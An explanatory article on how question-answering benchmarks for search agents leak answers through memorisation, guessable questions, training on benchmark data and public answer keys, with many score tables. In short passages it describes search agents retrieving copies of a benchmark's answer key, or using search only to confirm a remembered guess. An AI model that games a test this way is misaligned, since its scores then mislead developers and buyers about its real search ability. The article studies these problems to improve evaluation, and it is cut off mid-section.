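# Data leakage in question-answering benchmarks for search-enabled language models

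## Search agents and the question sets used to test them

A search agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) that issues search queries, opens web pages and decides when to stop and answer. Several companies sell such agents as research assistants, and both buyers and developers want to know which ones search well. The usual test is a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers. An agent's score is the share it answers correctly. Most benchmarks in use are static, meaning their questions and reference answers don't change after publication. HotpotQA, SimpleQA and BrowseComp are three of the best known.

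A static benchmark is cheap to run and lets anyone compare this year's system with last year's. But its questions and answers are public, the facts behind them get older, and each new generation of models trains on more of the web. A model may then answer correctly without the searching that the test was supposed to require. Leakage is the general term for any way this happens.

### One question through the loop

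*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates what the searching involves. One member of Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band of the late 1980s, died just before the release of the album *Apple*, and the task is to name that person's former band.

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) describes a harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark and supplies its search and browsing tools. In this harness, the model writes out some reasoning before every step and then chooses to search, visit a page, or answer.

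In one possible run, the model first sends a query such as "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release" to find the dead member's name. The harness passes the query to a search engine and returns the top ten results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The model selects the encyclopedia article on the band, and the harness returns its full text, which identifies the dead member as the singer, Andrew Wood. The model can then search for "Andrew Wood earlier band", using a name that does not appear in the question. This search leads to an article on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by Malfunkshun, with Wood as lead singer. The model stops searching and answers "Malfunkshun".

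Zhang and colleagues allow five queries and five page visits per question in their standard set-up, which is plenty for these tasks. Harder tasks take far more. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a single attempt by an agent in training often requires hundreds of searches.

A model could also answer without searching, since one whose training text covered Seattle rock in some depth may already connect Wood with Malfunkshun. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. Researchers measure it by asking the questions without giving the model any search tools or documents. The model's closed-book accuracy is the share of these questions it answers correctly. How much parametric knowledge a model can have depends partly on its training cut-off, the date after which little or nothing entered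 its training data.

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if p is 20%, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. A pass@4 score can therefore be much higher than a single-attempt score even when the underlying ability is the same.

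### HotpotQA: reasoning over two paragraphs

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA before today's search agents existed. They focused on "multi-hop" reasoning, in which a system has to combine information from more than one document. They argued that a system could usually answer questions in earlier sets by matching them to a sentence or two in a single paragraph.

In pilot studies, the team showed crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets it was hard to think of a sensible multi-hop question, one that used all the paragraphs. The team instead built a graph of English Wikipedia, connecting one article to another whenever the first article's opening paragraph linked to the second, and sampled linked pairs from it. The link usually supplies what the team calls a bridge entity, which the reader must identify before finding the answer. For example, to find the birthday of Radiohead's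 singer, a reader must first identify him as Thom Yorke. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. About a quarter of the time, the procedure called for a comparison question about two items from the same hand-made list, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

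This produced 112,779 questions. The team put the easier ones in the training data and kept harder ones for testing in two settings. In the distractor setting, a system must find the answer in ten paragraphs, two that the question came from and eight others that resemble the question. In the full wiki setting, it must work from the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total. Answers are scored by exact match with the reference answer and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The team's baseline reached 45% exact match in the distractor setting and 25% in the full wiki setting, and they attributed most of the drop to the difficulty of retrieving both paragraphs.

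The full wiki setting is the part of HotpotQA closest to a search test, but it still differs considerably from the loop described above. The baseline program retrieved ten paragraphs at once, using the question as its query, and could not search again with a name found in those paragraphs. Yang and colleagues were already concerned about leakage, so they gave the two settings separate test questions, because the distractor version supplies the paragraphs that a full wiki system is supposed to find.

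The dataset paper reports that, in a sample of 100 test and development questions, 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2% had no answer.

### SimpleQA: what a model knows, and whether it knows that

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) designed SimpleQA, presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, as a simple test of factual accuracy and of whether models "know what they know". It was not intended to test search. Its 4,326 questions are short, and each has a single indisputable answer. One example is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

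"AI trainers", people OpenAI employs to produce and judge data, wrote the questions. Each trainer wrote a question, linked a web page that supported the answer, and then looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. The answers also had to be stable over time and available by 31 December 2023. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the set was flawed.

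A second language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Responses that were not attempted are counted separately because an ideal model would answer the questions it can get right and decline the rest. Wei and colleagues therefore use a summary score, F = 2CA / (C + A), which is the harmonic mean of C, the share of all questions answered correctly, and A, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and got 38.2% of all questions right, for an F of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right but declined 35% of the questions, which raised its F to 35.0. The two models are therefore about three points apart on F, compared with nine on plain accuracy.

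*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to fix wrong labels, duplicates and uneven topic coverage. It still presents the set as a measure of parametric knowledge.

Wei and colleagues adopted the date rule so that models with training cut-offs up to the end of 2023 could be compared fairly. The rule is sensible for a test of memory, but it is nearly the opposite of what one would want for a test of search, since every answer was on the web before current models finished training.

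### BrowseComp: easy to check, hard to find

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. It is the only one of the three benchmarks designed for browsing agents. For each of its 1,266 questions, the writers started with an obscure answer and then wrote a question from which that answer would be hard to find.

For example, a question writer who starts from the material on Malfunkshun could ask which band's only album appeared after the group had split up and its singer had died, on a label belonging to a member of a better-known band. The question contains no name to type into a search engine, and a great many bands are candidates, but anyone who proposes Malfunkshun can check that answer against one short article.

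*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes BrowseComp questions as easy to verify once the answer is known, though finding the evidence can take substantial exploration. This imbalance makes them attractive for testing search agents. The paper also identifies 232 questions whose answers English Wikipedia alone can fully support; the others presumably require the wider web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives some idea of how hard BrowseComp is for people. To qualify, its question writers had to solve two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search, and they had to work for at least two hours before giving up.

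The imbalance also has a drawback. An agent that starts with a good guess at the answer can skip the difficult search and just check the guess, which is easier.

### Borrowed tests and current scores

Before dedicated search benchmarks were available, developers typically tested search agents on conventional question sets such as SimpleQA, according to *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have continued to use these sets since. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, June 2026) used both SimpleQA and HotpotQA to compare ways of connecting models to search engines. The five models it tested, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 87.7% on SimpleQA with their providers' own search tools and 30.8% without search.

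Reusing existing question sets also causes problems unrelated to leakage. Aboah Boateng and colleagues report plain accuracy as their headline figures, which leaves out the credit for declining to answer that was central to SimpleQA. HotpotQA's exact-match rule suits programs that copy a phrase from a paragraph, but it can reject correct answers from models that add other words. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4, 78.1% of the answers opened with a phrase like "Based on the search results", and 62.3% of the answers that failed exact match contained the right answer.

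In late 2026, BrowseComp is the score developers advertise. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a BrowseComp result but none for SimpleQA or HotpotQA. The table below adds figures that R&D World (2026) collected from developers' own documents, and figures from Steel.dev's public leaderboard.

| System | BrowseComp | Conditions stated with the score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
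| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | several agents together | R&D World |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | best result at any effort setting | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | the source's own tooling | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | one agent, with search, page fetching and code execution; budget of 10 million tokens | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | best result at any effort setting | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | one agent | R&D World |

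A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does. Claude Mythos 5 appears in both the top and bottom rows, and the 5.3-point difference comes from letting several agents share the work. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 4.2 points in the same way, from 84.3% to 88.5%. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.1 points of each other, a difference of about fourteen answers on 1,266 questions. If one treats the questions as a random sample, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the order of those four models means very little.

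Systems differ in more than the number of agents. In the Steel.dev *BrowseComp* listing, the note for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions search, browsing and the programming language Python, while the note for GPT-5.5 gives a reasoning effort but no list of tools. The search engine also matters. Aboah Boateng and colleagues ran the same five models on SimpleQA through the same gateway with two commercial search services, and average accuracy was 86.1% with one and 83.3% with the other.

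### From a high score to search ability

A reader who sees 91.5% on BrowseComp will naturally conclude that the system is very good at searching, and better at it than one with 88%. The reasoning behind that conclusion usually goes unstated. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. A model cannot answer the questions without searching.
2. The agent reaches its answers through retrieved evidence.
3. No copy of the answer key is within the agent's reach.
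4. All the systems work under comparable search conditions.

"Evidence" here must mean documents that establish the answer and are not copies of the test. Otherwise, an agent could meet the evidence requirement by finding the answer key and copying the answer. Comparable conditions matter for ranking systems against each other, but may not be necessary for testing whether a single agent can search at all.

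Each premise can fail, and the Malfunkshun question is enough to show how.

- **Searching is necessary.** This fails when the answer is already part of the model's parametric knowledge, and *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book pass@4 as high as 44.5% on BrowseComp.
- **The answer comes from evidence.** This fails when the agent guesses "Malfunkshun" at the outset and searches for the name mainly to confirm it.
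- **The answer key is out of reach.** This fails when a query brings up a page with the benchmark question and its answer side by side, as Han and colleagues observed with copies on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face.
- **Conditions are comparable.** This fails when one agent has five queries and five page visits while another has a budget of ten million tokens or a team of helpers.

The first two failures are different. A model that can name Malfunkshun with its tools switched off may still, with the tools on, read both articles and take the answer from them. Closed-book success means that a right answer is no longer useful evidence of a search, since the agent would probably have scored the point either way, but it does not prove that the agent skipped the search. Finding out what the agent did requires checking its queries and the pages it opened, or changing what it can find.

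The premises also need separate fixes. Blocking every website that hosts the answer key doesn't change what the model has memorized. Questions about last month's events avoid this problem, but later agents can find the answers once they are online. Even with a new question whose answer key is nowhere on the web, the ranking is unfair if one developer's agent may open five pages and another's may open five hundred.

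## Answers the model remembers from training

A benchmark question tests search only if the model would get it wrong without searching. Published questions can fail this condition in three ways.

If a model's training text included a copy of the HotpotQA file, the model may have been trained on the whole question about Mother Love Bone with its answer, "Malfunkshun", next to it. It can then reproduce the answer without linking the band to any person. Such a question is a memorised item. Pretraining contamination usually means that test questions and their answers were in the training data.

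A model can also connect Andrew Wood with Malfunkshun without having seen HotpotQA, if its training text contained enough ordinary writing about Seattle rock. The connection is then a known fact rather than a leaked answer, and deleting every copy of HotpotQA from the training data would not remove it.

A model can also guess an answer from the wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock in September 2025, an event they expected to fall after the models' training cut-offs. Several leading models, including GPT-5.2, correctly named the CIA without internet access. The researchers attribute this to the models inferring the answer from the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

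All three spoil a test of search because the agent earns the point whether or not it can search. The distinction matters when repairing the test, because keeping the answer key out of the training data protects only against memorised items. Even a question about yesterday's news can be guessable.

Papers often fail to distinguish memorised benchmark data from general knowledge. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct answer given without the source documents as a sign of "knowledge leakage" from memorised benchmark data, although a model that had learned the fact from other text would give the same answer. *DeepStress* (2026) is more careful in describing HotpotQA. It says that the benchmark's answers often involve general knowledge that models may store, and that the Wikipedia text behind it has probably been in their training data.

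### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

Researchers found guessable answers in HotpotQA within a year of its release. Their experiments showed that a system may need only a small part of a question to answer it. Most of the experiments used the distractor setting, which supplies ten paragraphs, so they are not closed-book results.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a program that reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the most promising one, so it cannot combine information from two paragraphs. It still reached an F1 of 67, while the best multi-hop systems of the time scored just under 70.

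One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. A reader is meant to identify the animal (the bonobo) and then look up its former name (the pygmy chimpanzee). But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer without reading about the reserve. When the team cut every question to five words, starting from the question word (in this case, "What is the former name"), the program's F1 fell only to 52.

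Min and colleagues also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the wrong paragraphs were too easy to rule out. Another 26 included more conditions than needed to find the answer, and 8 were one-step questions. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a program that scored each sentence independently. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of questions, compared with 5% for a random choice. For example, one question is where the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. A sentence about the Oberoi Group shares so many words with the question that a program can find "Delhi" without working out how the family and the company are related. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*,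 found the same kind of word matching, and strong systems did much worse on an adversarial version of the test.

Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A program given only the question and the options chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a program that was also given the accompanying paragraphs. The wrong options were random names from those paragraphs, so many were presumably the wrong kind of thing, such as a person when the answer was a city.

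Probably less than half of this carries over to a search agent. An agent on the open web isn't given ten paragraphs from which to pick the only animal, and when Min and colleagues made their program work from all of Wikipedia, its F1 dropped to 38. Two weaknesses do carry over. An agent can answer the Oberoi question with a single query, so a correct answer is poor evidence of multi-step searching. Comparison questions also include the possible answers, so a random guess at "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" has a 50% chance of being right.

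### Tests for recall

The most direct test for memorised items is to check for text overlap, meaning long runs of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. This test requires access to the training data, which developers of leading models rarely publish. It also misses reworded or translated copies, and a match does not prove that the model retained the item.

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. One method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. If the exact wording of a test question has much lower perplexity than similar sentences, the model has probably trained on it. Another method, guided completion, gives the model the first part of a test item and checks whether it continues the item word for word. Neither method requires access to the training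 data, but calculating perplexity requires word probabilities that many commercial services withhold. A plainly worded question may have low perplexity even if the model never trained on it, and both methods can miss a question if the model has retained the answer but not the wording.

Text overlap and membership inference are not designed to detect facts a model learned in training or answers it can guess, which is a serious gap when a benchmark is meant to test search.

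Researchers measure closed-book accuracy by removing the context from each question, which is a crude but useful test. It can detect memorised items, known facts and guessable answers, but cannot distinguish between them. It also tends to underestimate what the model could produce, because the result depends on the prompt and the sample. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3% on HotpotQA when it answered directly and 9.2% when it reasoned first. Fang and colleagues got 26% from the same model on a different selection of HotpotQA questions. One wrong closed-book answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is missing from the model.

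In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) asked the model each question ten times without documents and recorded the share r of correct answers. When comparing the costs of search systems, they weighted each question by −log₂ r. A question the model always gets right has weight 0, one it gets right half the time has weight 1, and one it gets right one time in ten has weight 3.3. This weighting keeps the whole benchmark in use but gives little credit for retrieval the model did not need.

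The last approach alters the context or the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *DeepStress* changes the facts in the supporting documents and observes how an agent handles the conflict with what it learned in training. Fang and colleagues also rewrite documents, to repair benchmarks, but they first reworded HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals and left the documents unchanged. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

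Fang and colleagues attribute these answers to memory, but word matching could also explain them. The unchanged documents still contain the original answer, so a model that matched a few words of the question to a sentence, as the programs of 2019 did, would give that answer. The results of Fang and colleagues' test with harmless rephrasing are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o lost 12 points on rephrased HotpotQA questions, which is consistent with having memorised the original wording, but the small model Phi-4 gained 5 points on rephrased HotpotQA questions and 17 on another benchmark.

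Altering the context can also miss remembered answers. A model may have the true answer in its weights and still follow the altered document. It would then pass the test, even though it would get the original question right with its search tools switched off.

### Closed-book scores

Fang and colleagues tested models on three multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with the documents removed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows a selection of these results as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. It also includes a newer model that Jenkins and colleagues tested on other samples of the same benchmarks.

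| Model, without documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 | Fang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 | Fang and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 30 | 13 | Fang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 28 | 12 | Fang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 27 | 7 | Fang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 | Jenkins and colleagues |

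Fang and colleagues used versions of these benchmarks with about 200 questions each, which gives a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for a score near 40%. The ranking of the top three models on HotpotQA is therefore unreliable. The team concludes that larger models show more leakage, but the two Qwen3 models score about the same on HotpotQA, although one is four times as large as the other.

The gap between HotpotQA and MuSiQue is much too large to be noise. Fang and colleagues suggest that it arises partly because older benchmarks have had more time to get into training data, and partly because of how MuSiQue was built. *MuSiQue* (2021) chains single-step questions together so that the answer to one becomes part of the next, and selects chains that require connected reasoning. Jenkins and colleagues attribute the gap to HotpotQA's well-known shortcuts and its reliance on general Wikipedia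 knowledge.

Gemini 3 Flash may score lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA partly because MuSiQue questions often need more steps. In the MuSiQue sample that Jenkins and colleagues used, about half the questions need two steps, a third need three and a sixth need four. If the model knew each fact independently with probability 0.63, it would answer about 40% of two-step questions, which matches its HotpotQA score, and about 31% of MuSiQue's mix. It actually scored 17.8% on MuSiQue, so longer chains could account for less than half of the difference. Rarer facts, fewer shortcuts and fewer memorised items could each explain some of the rest, but closed-book scores cannot separate their effects.

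Memory could supply much of a model's score on some search benchmarks. On HotpotQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.5% without documents and 57.2% with a single round of retrieval, so its closed-book score was more than two thirds of its score with retrieval. On MuSiQue, it scored 17.8% without documents and 26.6% with a single round of retrieval, while the full *GRASP* system reached 50.5%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a single round of retrieval lowered the score from 39.6% to 36.1%.

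SimpleQA shows how quickly a benchmark can become outdated. Zhang and colleagues write that the best models reach 62.5% on it without internet access. That number comes from a chart in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025), which does not specify whether GPT-4.5 had search tools. It almost certainly did not, because the same chart lists GPT-4o at 38.2%, exactly its score in the original SimpleQA paper, and models with search score far higher.

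The rise in SimpleQA scores from 38.2% to 62.5% with GPT-4.5 could have happened without contamination. OpenAI attributes the model's broader knowledge to more computing power and data in pretraining, and to changes in the model's design. SimpleQA's questions were filtered to be hard for GPT-4-era models, but this did not keep them hard for the next generation.

Updating the answers only partly solves the problem. FreshQA keeps its questions fixed but revises the answers as the world changes. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, working offline, correctly answered 74.3% of the questions overall and 46.8% of those whose answers change fastest. They point out that many of these answers change slowly and predictably.

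### How much search adds

If models remember many of the answers from training, adding a search engine should raise their scores only a little. The comparison of search providers by Aboah Boateng and colleagues can test this. The table shows the percentage of questions each of their five models answered correctly. "Own search" is the model developer's search tool, and BrightData is the commercial search service that did best on HotpotQA overall.

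| Model | SimpleQA, no search | SimpleQA, own search | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, own search | HotpotQA, BrightData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 | 85.6 | 29.3 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3 | 85.9 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 88.0 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 88.7 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
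| Average | 30.8 | 87.7 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 42.8 |

On HotpotQA, the developers' own search tools added about two points on average, and BrightData added between five and six. GPT-4o scored slightly lower with each of the six search set-ups than with no search. HotpotQA is a poor benchmark for choosing between search tools because search makes so little difference to the scores.

Memory is not the whole explanation, however. Exact-match scoring again penalises wordy answers, which may explain much of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4's 32.6% with its own search tool and its 43.3% with BrightData. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since the best system in the experiments by Jenkins and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Flash's HotpotQA score from 39.5% to 67.8%, although it searched a small collection that was certain to contain the right paragraphs. The web-search set-ups evidently failed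 on many questions whose answers the models did not already know. Aboah Boateng and colleagues suggest that multi-step questions need more planning and repeated searching than their systems did.

SimpleQA gives nearly the opposite result. The five models score between 9.7% and 54.9% without search, and between 85.6% and 90.5% with their own search tools. SimpleQA did test search for GPT-4o-mini, at least, since about 76 of its 86 points depended on the tool. The effect of memory on a benchmark therefore depends on the model as well as the questions, and a test that is informative for a small model can be nearly useless for a large one.

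### Many attempts without search against one with it

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that models without search can match or beat models with it on static benchmarks. The claim rests on a preliminary experiment with six question sets, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. For each model and set, the team calculated

Δₖ = pass@k without search − pass@1 with search.

A positive Δₖ means that k attempts from memory beat one attempt with retrieval. As k grew, Δₖ became positive for most models on the multi-hop sets. The team concludes that these benchmarks reward memorised knowledge, and that retrieval sometimes hurts performance by bringing in distracting or outdated text.

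Δₖ compares k attempts from memory with a single attempt with search. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of being right from memory and a 45% chance with search. If attempts are independent, as in the earlier pass@k example, four attempts from memory give 59%, so Δ₄ is +14 points and memory appears to do better. Four attempts with search would give 91%. Real attempts are not independent, so the gains from extra attempts would be smaller, but pass@k cannot fall as k increases. A change in Δₖ from negative to positive at large k is therefore not evidence that retrieval hurts. The 2WikiMultihopQA result from Jenkins and colleagues is better evidence for that, because both sides had one attempt.

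Pass@k also rewards guessing. On a question with two possible answers, four random guesses include the correct answer 94% of the time. Picking out the correct attempt then requires the answer key, which a user of the system would not have.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a high pass@k without search means the model can produce the right answer from its weights or by guessing, even if it usually doesn't. This matters because an agent can use its search tool to check a handful of candidate answers. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* also predicts that further training could make the model give the right answer on the first attempt more often.

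### Training on the benchmark's own questions

Developers also train search agents on these question sets. In *Search-R1*, an influential example, Jin and colleagues combined the training questions of HotpotQA with those of Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer. The model therefore received the same reward whether it remembered the answer or searched for it.

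HotpotQA's test questions are separate from its training questions, so this isn't contamination. But both come from the same network of Wikipedia articles and the same writing procedure, and a model could pick up relevant facts, typical question patterns and the expected form of an answer. Jin and colleagues ran a useful control, in which they trained the model on the same questions with no search engine. The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B. (The untrained scores are from the version tuned to follow instructions, and the others start from the base version.)

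| Test set | Training questions from this set? | Untrained, no search | Trained, no search | Trained with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | yes | 18.3 | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| Natural Questions | yes | 13.4 | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | no | 40.8 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | no | 14.0 | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | no | 25.0 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | no | 3.1 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | no | 12.0 | 29.6 | 43.2 |

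Training without search raised the HotpotQA score by about 6 points. It also raised TriviaQA by 13 points and Bamboogle by nearly 18, although it used no questions from either. Those two gains would probably have been much smaller than 6 points if the model had mainly been learning HotpotQA's facts. More likely, training made the model better at producing what it already knew, in the short form that exact match requires. Adding search raised the HotpotQA score by another 19 points. The model also learned to search more often as training went on, even though it was not explicitly rewarded for searching.

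Training on HotpotQA teaches an agent something about searching, but it also makes the agent's HotpotQA score weaker evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Question sets outside the training data are a better guide to that.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) still trains agents on 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, then tests them on held-out questions from the same three sets plus Bamboogle and PopQA. Its default model is Qwen3-8B, which Fang and colleagues found already answered more than a quarter of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions without documents.

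## Search used to confirm a remembered answer

Closed-book tests measure what a model can answer without searching, but not how it uses a search tool, which matters if the model already remembers an answer.

For the Mother Love Bone question, one agent might reach Malfunkshun through Andrew Wood, as in the run described earlier. Another might suspect Malfunkshun from the start, search for "Malfunkshun Andrew Wood", open one article that confirms it, and stop. Both answers are marked correct and both agents can cite a real article, but only the first agent learned the answer by searching.

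*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) calls the second pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence, in which an agent guesses an answer from parametric knowledge and uses search mainly to confirm it. The guess may come from general knowledge or from a leaked answer key. The paper looks for this pattern by removing the agents' search tools, by restoring the tools but removing the supporting evidence, and by tracing where the agents' queries came from.

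### BrowseComp without tools

For the closed-book test, the team gave six models four attempts at each question in four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, a set of general assistant tasks called GAIA, and a set of hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH. Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is less surprising because that benchmark is meant to test expert knowledge.

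On BrowseComp itself, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score, 44.5%. That is high for questions meant to be hard to search for, but a model that has learned enough rock history could recognise the band Malfunkshun from a few clues.

MiniMax's score is also odd for a model of its size. MiniMax has 230 billion weights, but it outscored Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion and scored 25.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion and scored 20.4%. Larger models usually know more, so breadth of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the result. Training on BrowseComp's own questions, or on very similar ones, could also produce such a score.

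Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) report lower figures in *Glasseek*. They asked models to answer BrowseComp questions in a single turn, without web or local file access. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, while open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. The researchers, too, suspect that a strong model may guess candidates that fit some of the clues and then use search only to verify them.

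The choice of models explains much of the difference, since a model with 35 billion weights can store far fewer obscure facts than the models tested in *LiveBrowseComp*. The number of attempts also matters, because MiniMax's 44.5% is a pass@4 score. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 13.7%, if it had the same chance on every question, to 44.5%, if it always got some questions right and never got the others. If GPT-5.5 averages 28% on one attempt, its pass@4 could be anywhere from 28% to 73%. GPT-5.5 may therefore know more of the answers than MiniMax does, despite its lower reported score.

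The closed-book prompt probably raised the *LiveBrowseComp* scores as well, because it told models to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues and to make their best guess when uncertain. These instructions are reasonable for this purpose, because an agent can search for a candidate that it wouldn't give as a final answer.

These results contradict an assumption in *DeepStress* (July 2026), which used questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. *DeepStress* states that models could not answer these questions without documents because the collection was too recent. But a recent collection can contain old facts that models already know, and the *LiveBrowseComp* team's comparison lists closed-book scores between 19.7% and 44.5% on BrowseComp-Plus. The assumption nearly held for the mostly small systems in *DeepStress*, which scored between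 0% and 2% on BrowseComp-Plus without search, compared with 19% to 69% on HotpotQA. The *DeepStress* results are therefore probably sound, but anyone repeating the experiment with a larger model would need a new closed-book baseline.

### Comparing the gains from search

If two models start from different closed-book scores, their scores with tools don't show which one gained more from searching. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points from them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. One can compare them by total score, by raw gain, or by the gain as a share of the questions that the model had not already answered:

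share = gain / (100 − closed-book score).

For MiniMax, this is 28.5 / 55.5, or 51.4%. For DeepSeek, it is 49.4 / 79.6, or 62.1%.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Pass@4 with tools | Raw gain | Gain as a share of unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 | 28.5 | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 | 49.4 | 62.1% |

MiniMax is 3.2 points ahead on total score, but DeepSeek is ahead on both measures of gain. Someone choosing a model by its BrowseComp score would pick MiniMax, although DeepSeek appears to be better at finding answers it doesn't already know.

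Raw gain understates how much search helps a model that starts with a high score, because that model has less room to improve. *AgentHop* (2026), a multiple-choice test built on citations between scientific papers, compared 19 models with and without tools. Models with weaker closed-book scores generally gained more, partly because they had more room to improve. In a more extreme case from *CMASS* (2026), a model called Sol scored 89.7% on HotpotQA without documents and 94.6% with retrieval. The gain was only 4.9 points, which is 48% of the improvement possible.

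The share corrects for this, but it is accurate only if a model with tools still gets right every question it got right without them. That isn't always the case, because three of the models in *AgentHop* did worse with tools than without. Suppose that MiniMax, when it searched, got wrong 6 points' worth of questions that it had answered correctly from memory. To reach the same total, it must have gained 34.5 points from search, which is 62% of the questions it had missed without tools and about the same share as DeepSeek's.

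Comparing the two models by this share also assumes that their remaining questions are equally hard. MiniMax's are probably harder, because MiniMax is good at guessing and still missed each of them four times.

Finally, the comparison needs closed-book scores measured in the same way. The team switched off DeepSeek's reasoning mode for the closed-book test but left MiniMax's uncontrolled, so DeepSeek's baseline may be too low and its gain too large. The baseline would have to be about 38% for its advantage in the share to disappear. (The paper also gives DeepSeek's closed-book score as 22.5% in its BrowseComp-Plus comparison. Using that figure lowers the share only to 61.0%.)

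I would not put much weight on the total scores either.

 Averaged over single attempts with tools, DeepSeek is slightly ahead on BrowseComp, by 61.4% to 60.4%.

### Search with the supporting evidence removed

For the second diagnostic, the team built a search index from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left out every document labelled as supporting the answer. Agents could search as usual, but nothing they found could establish the right answer. The table compares their pass@4 scores with those from the closed-book test.

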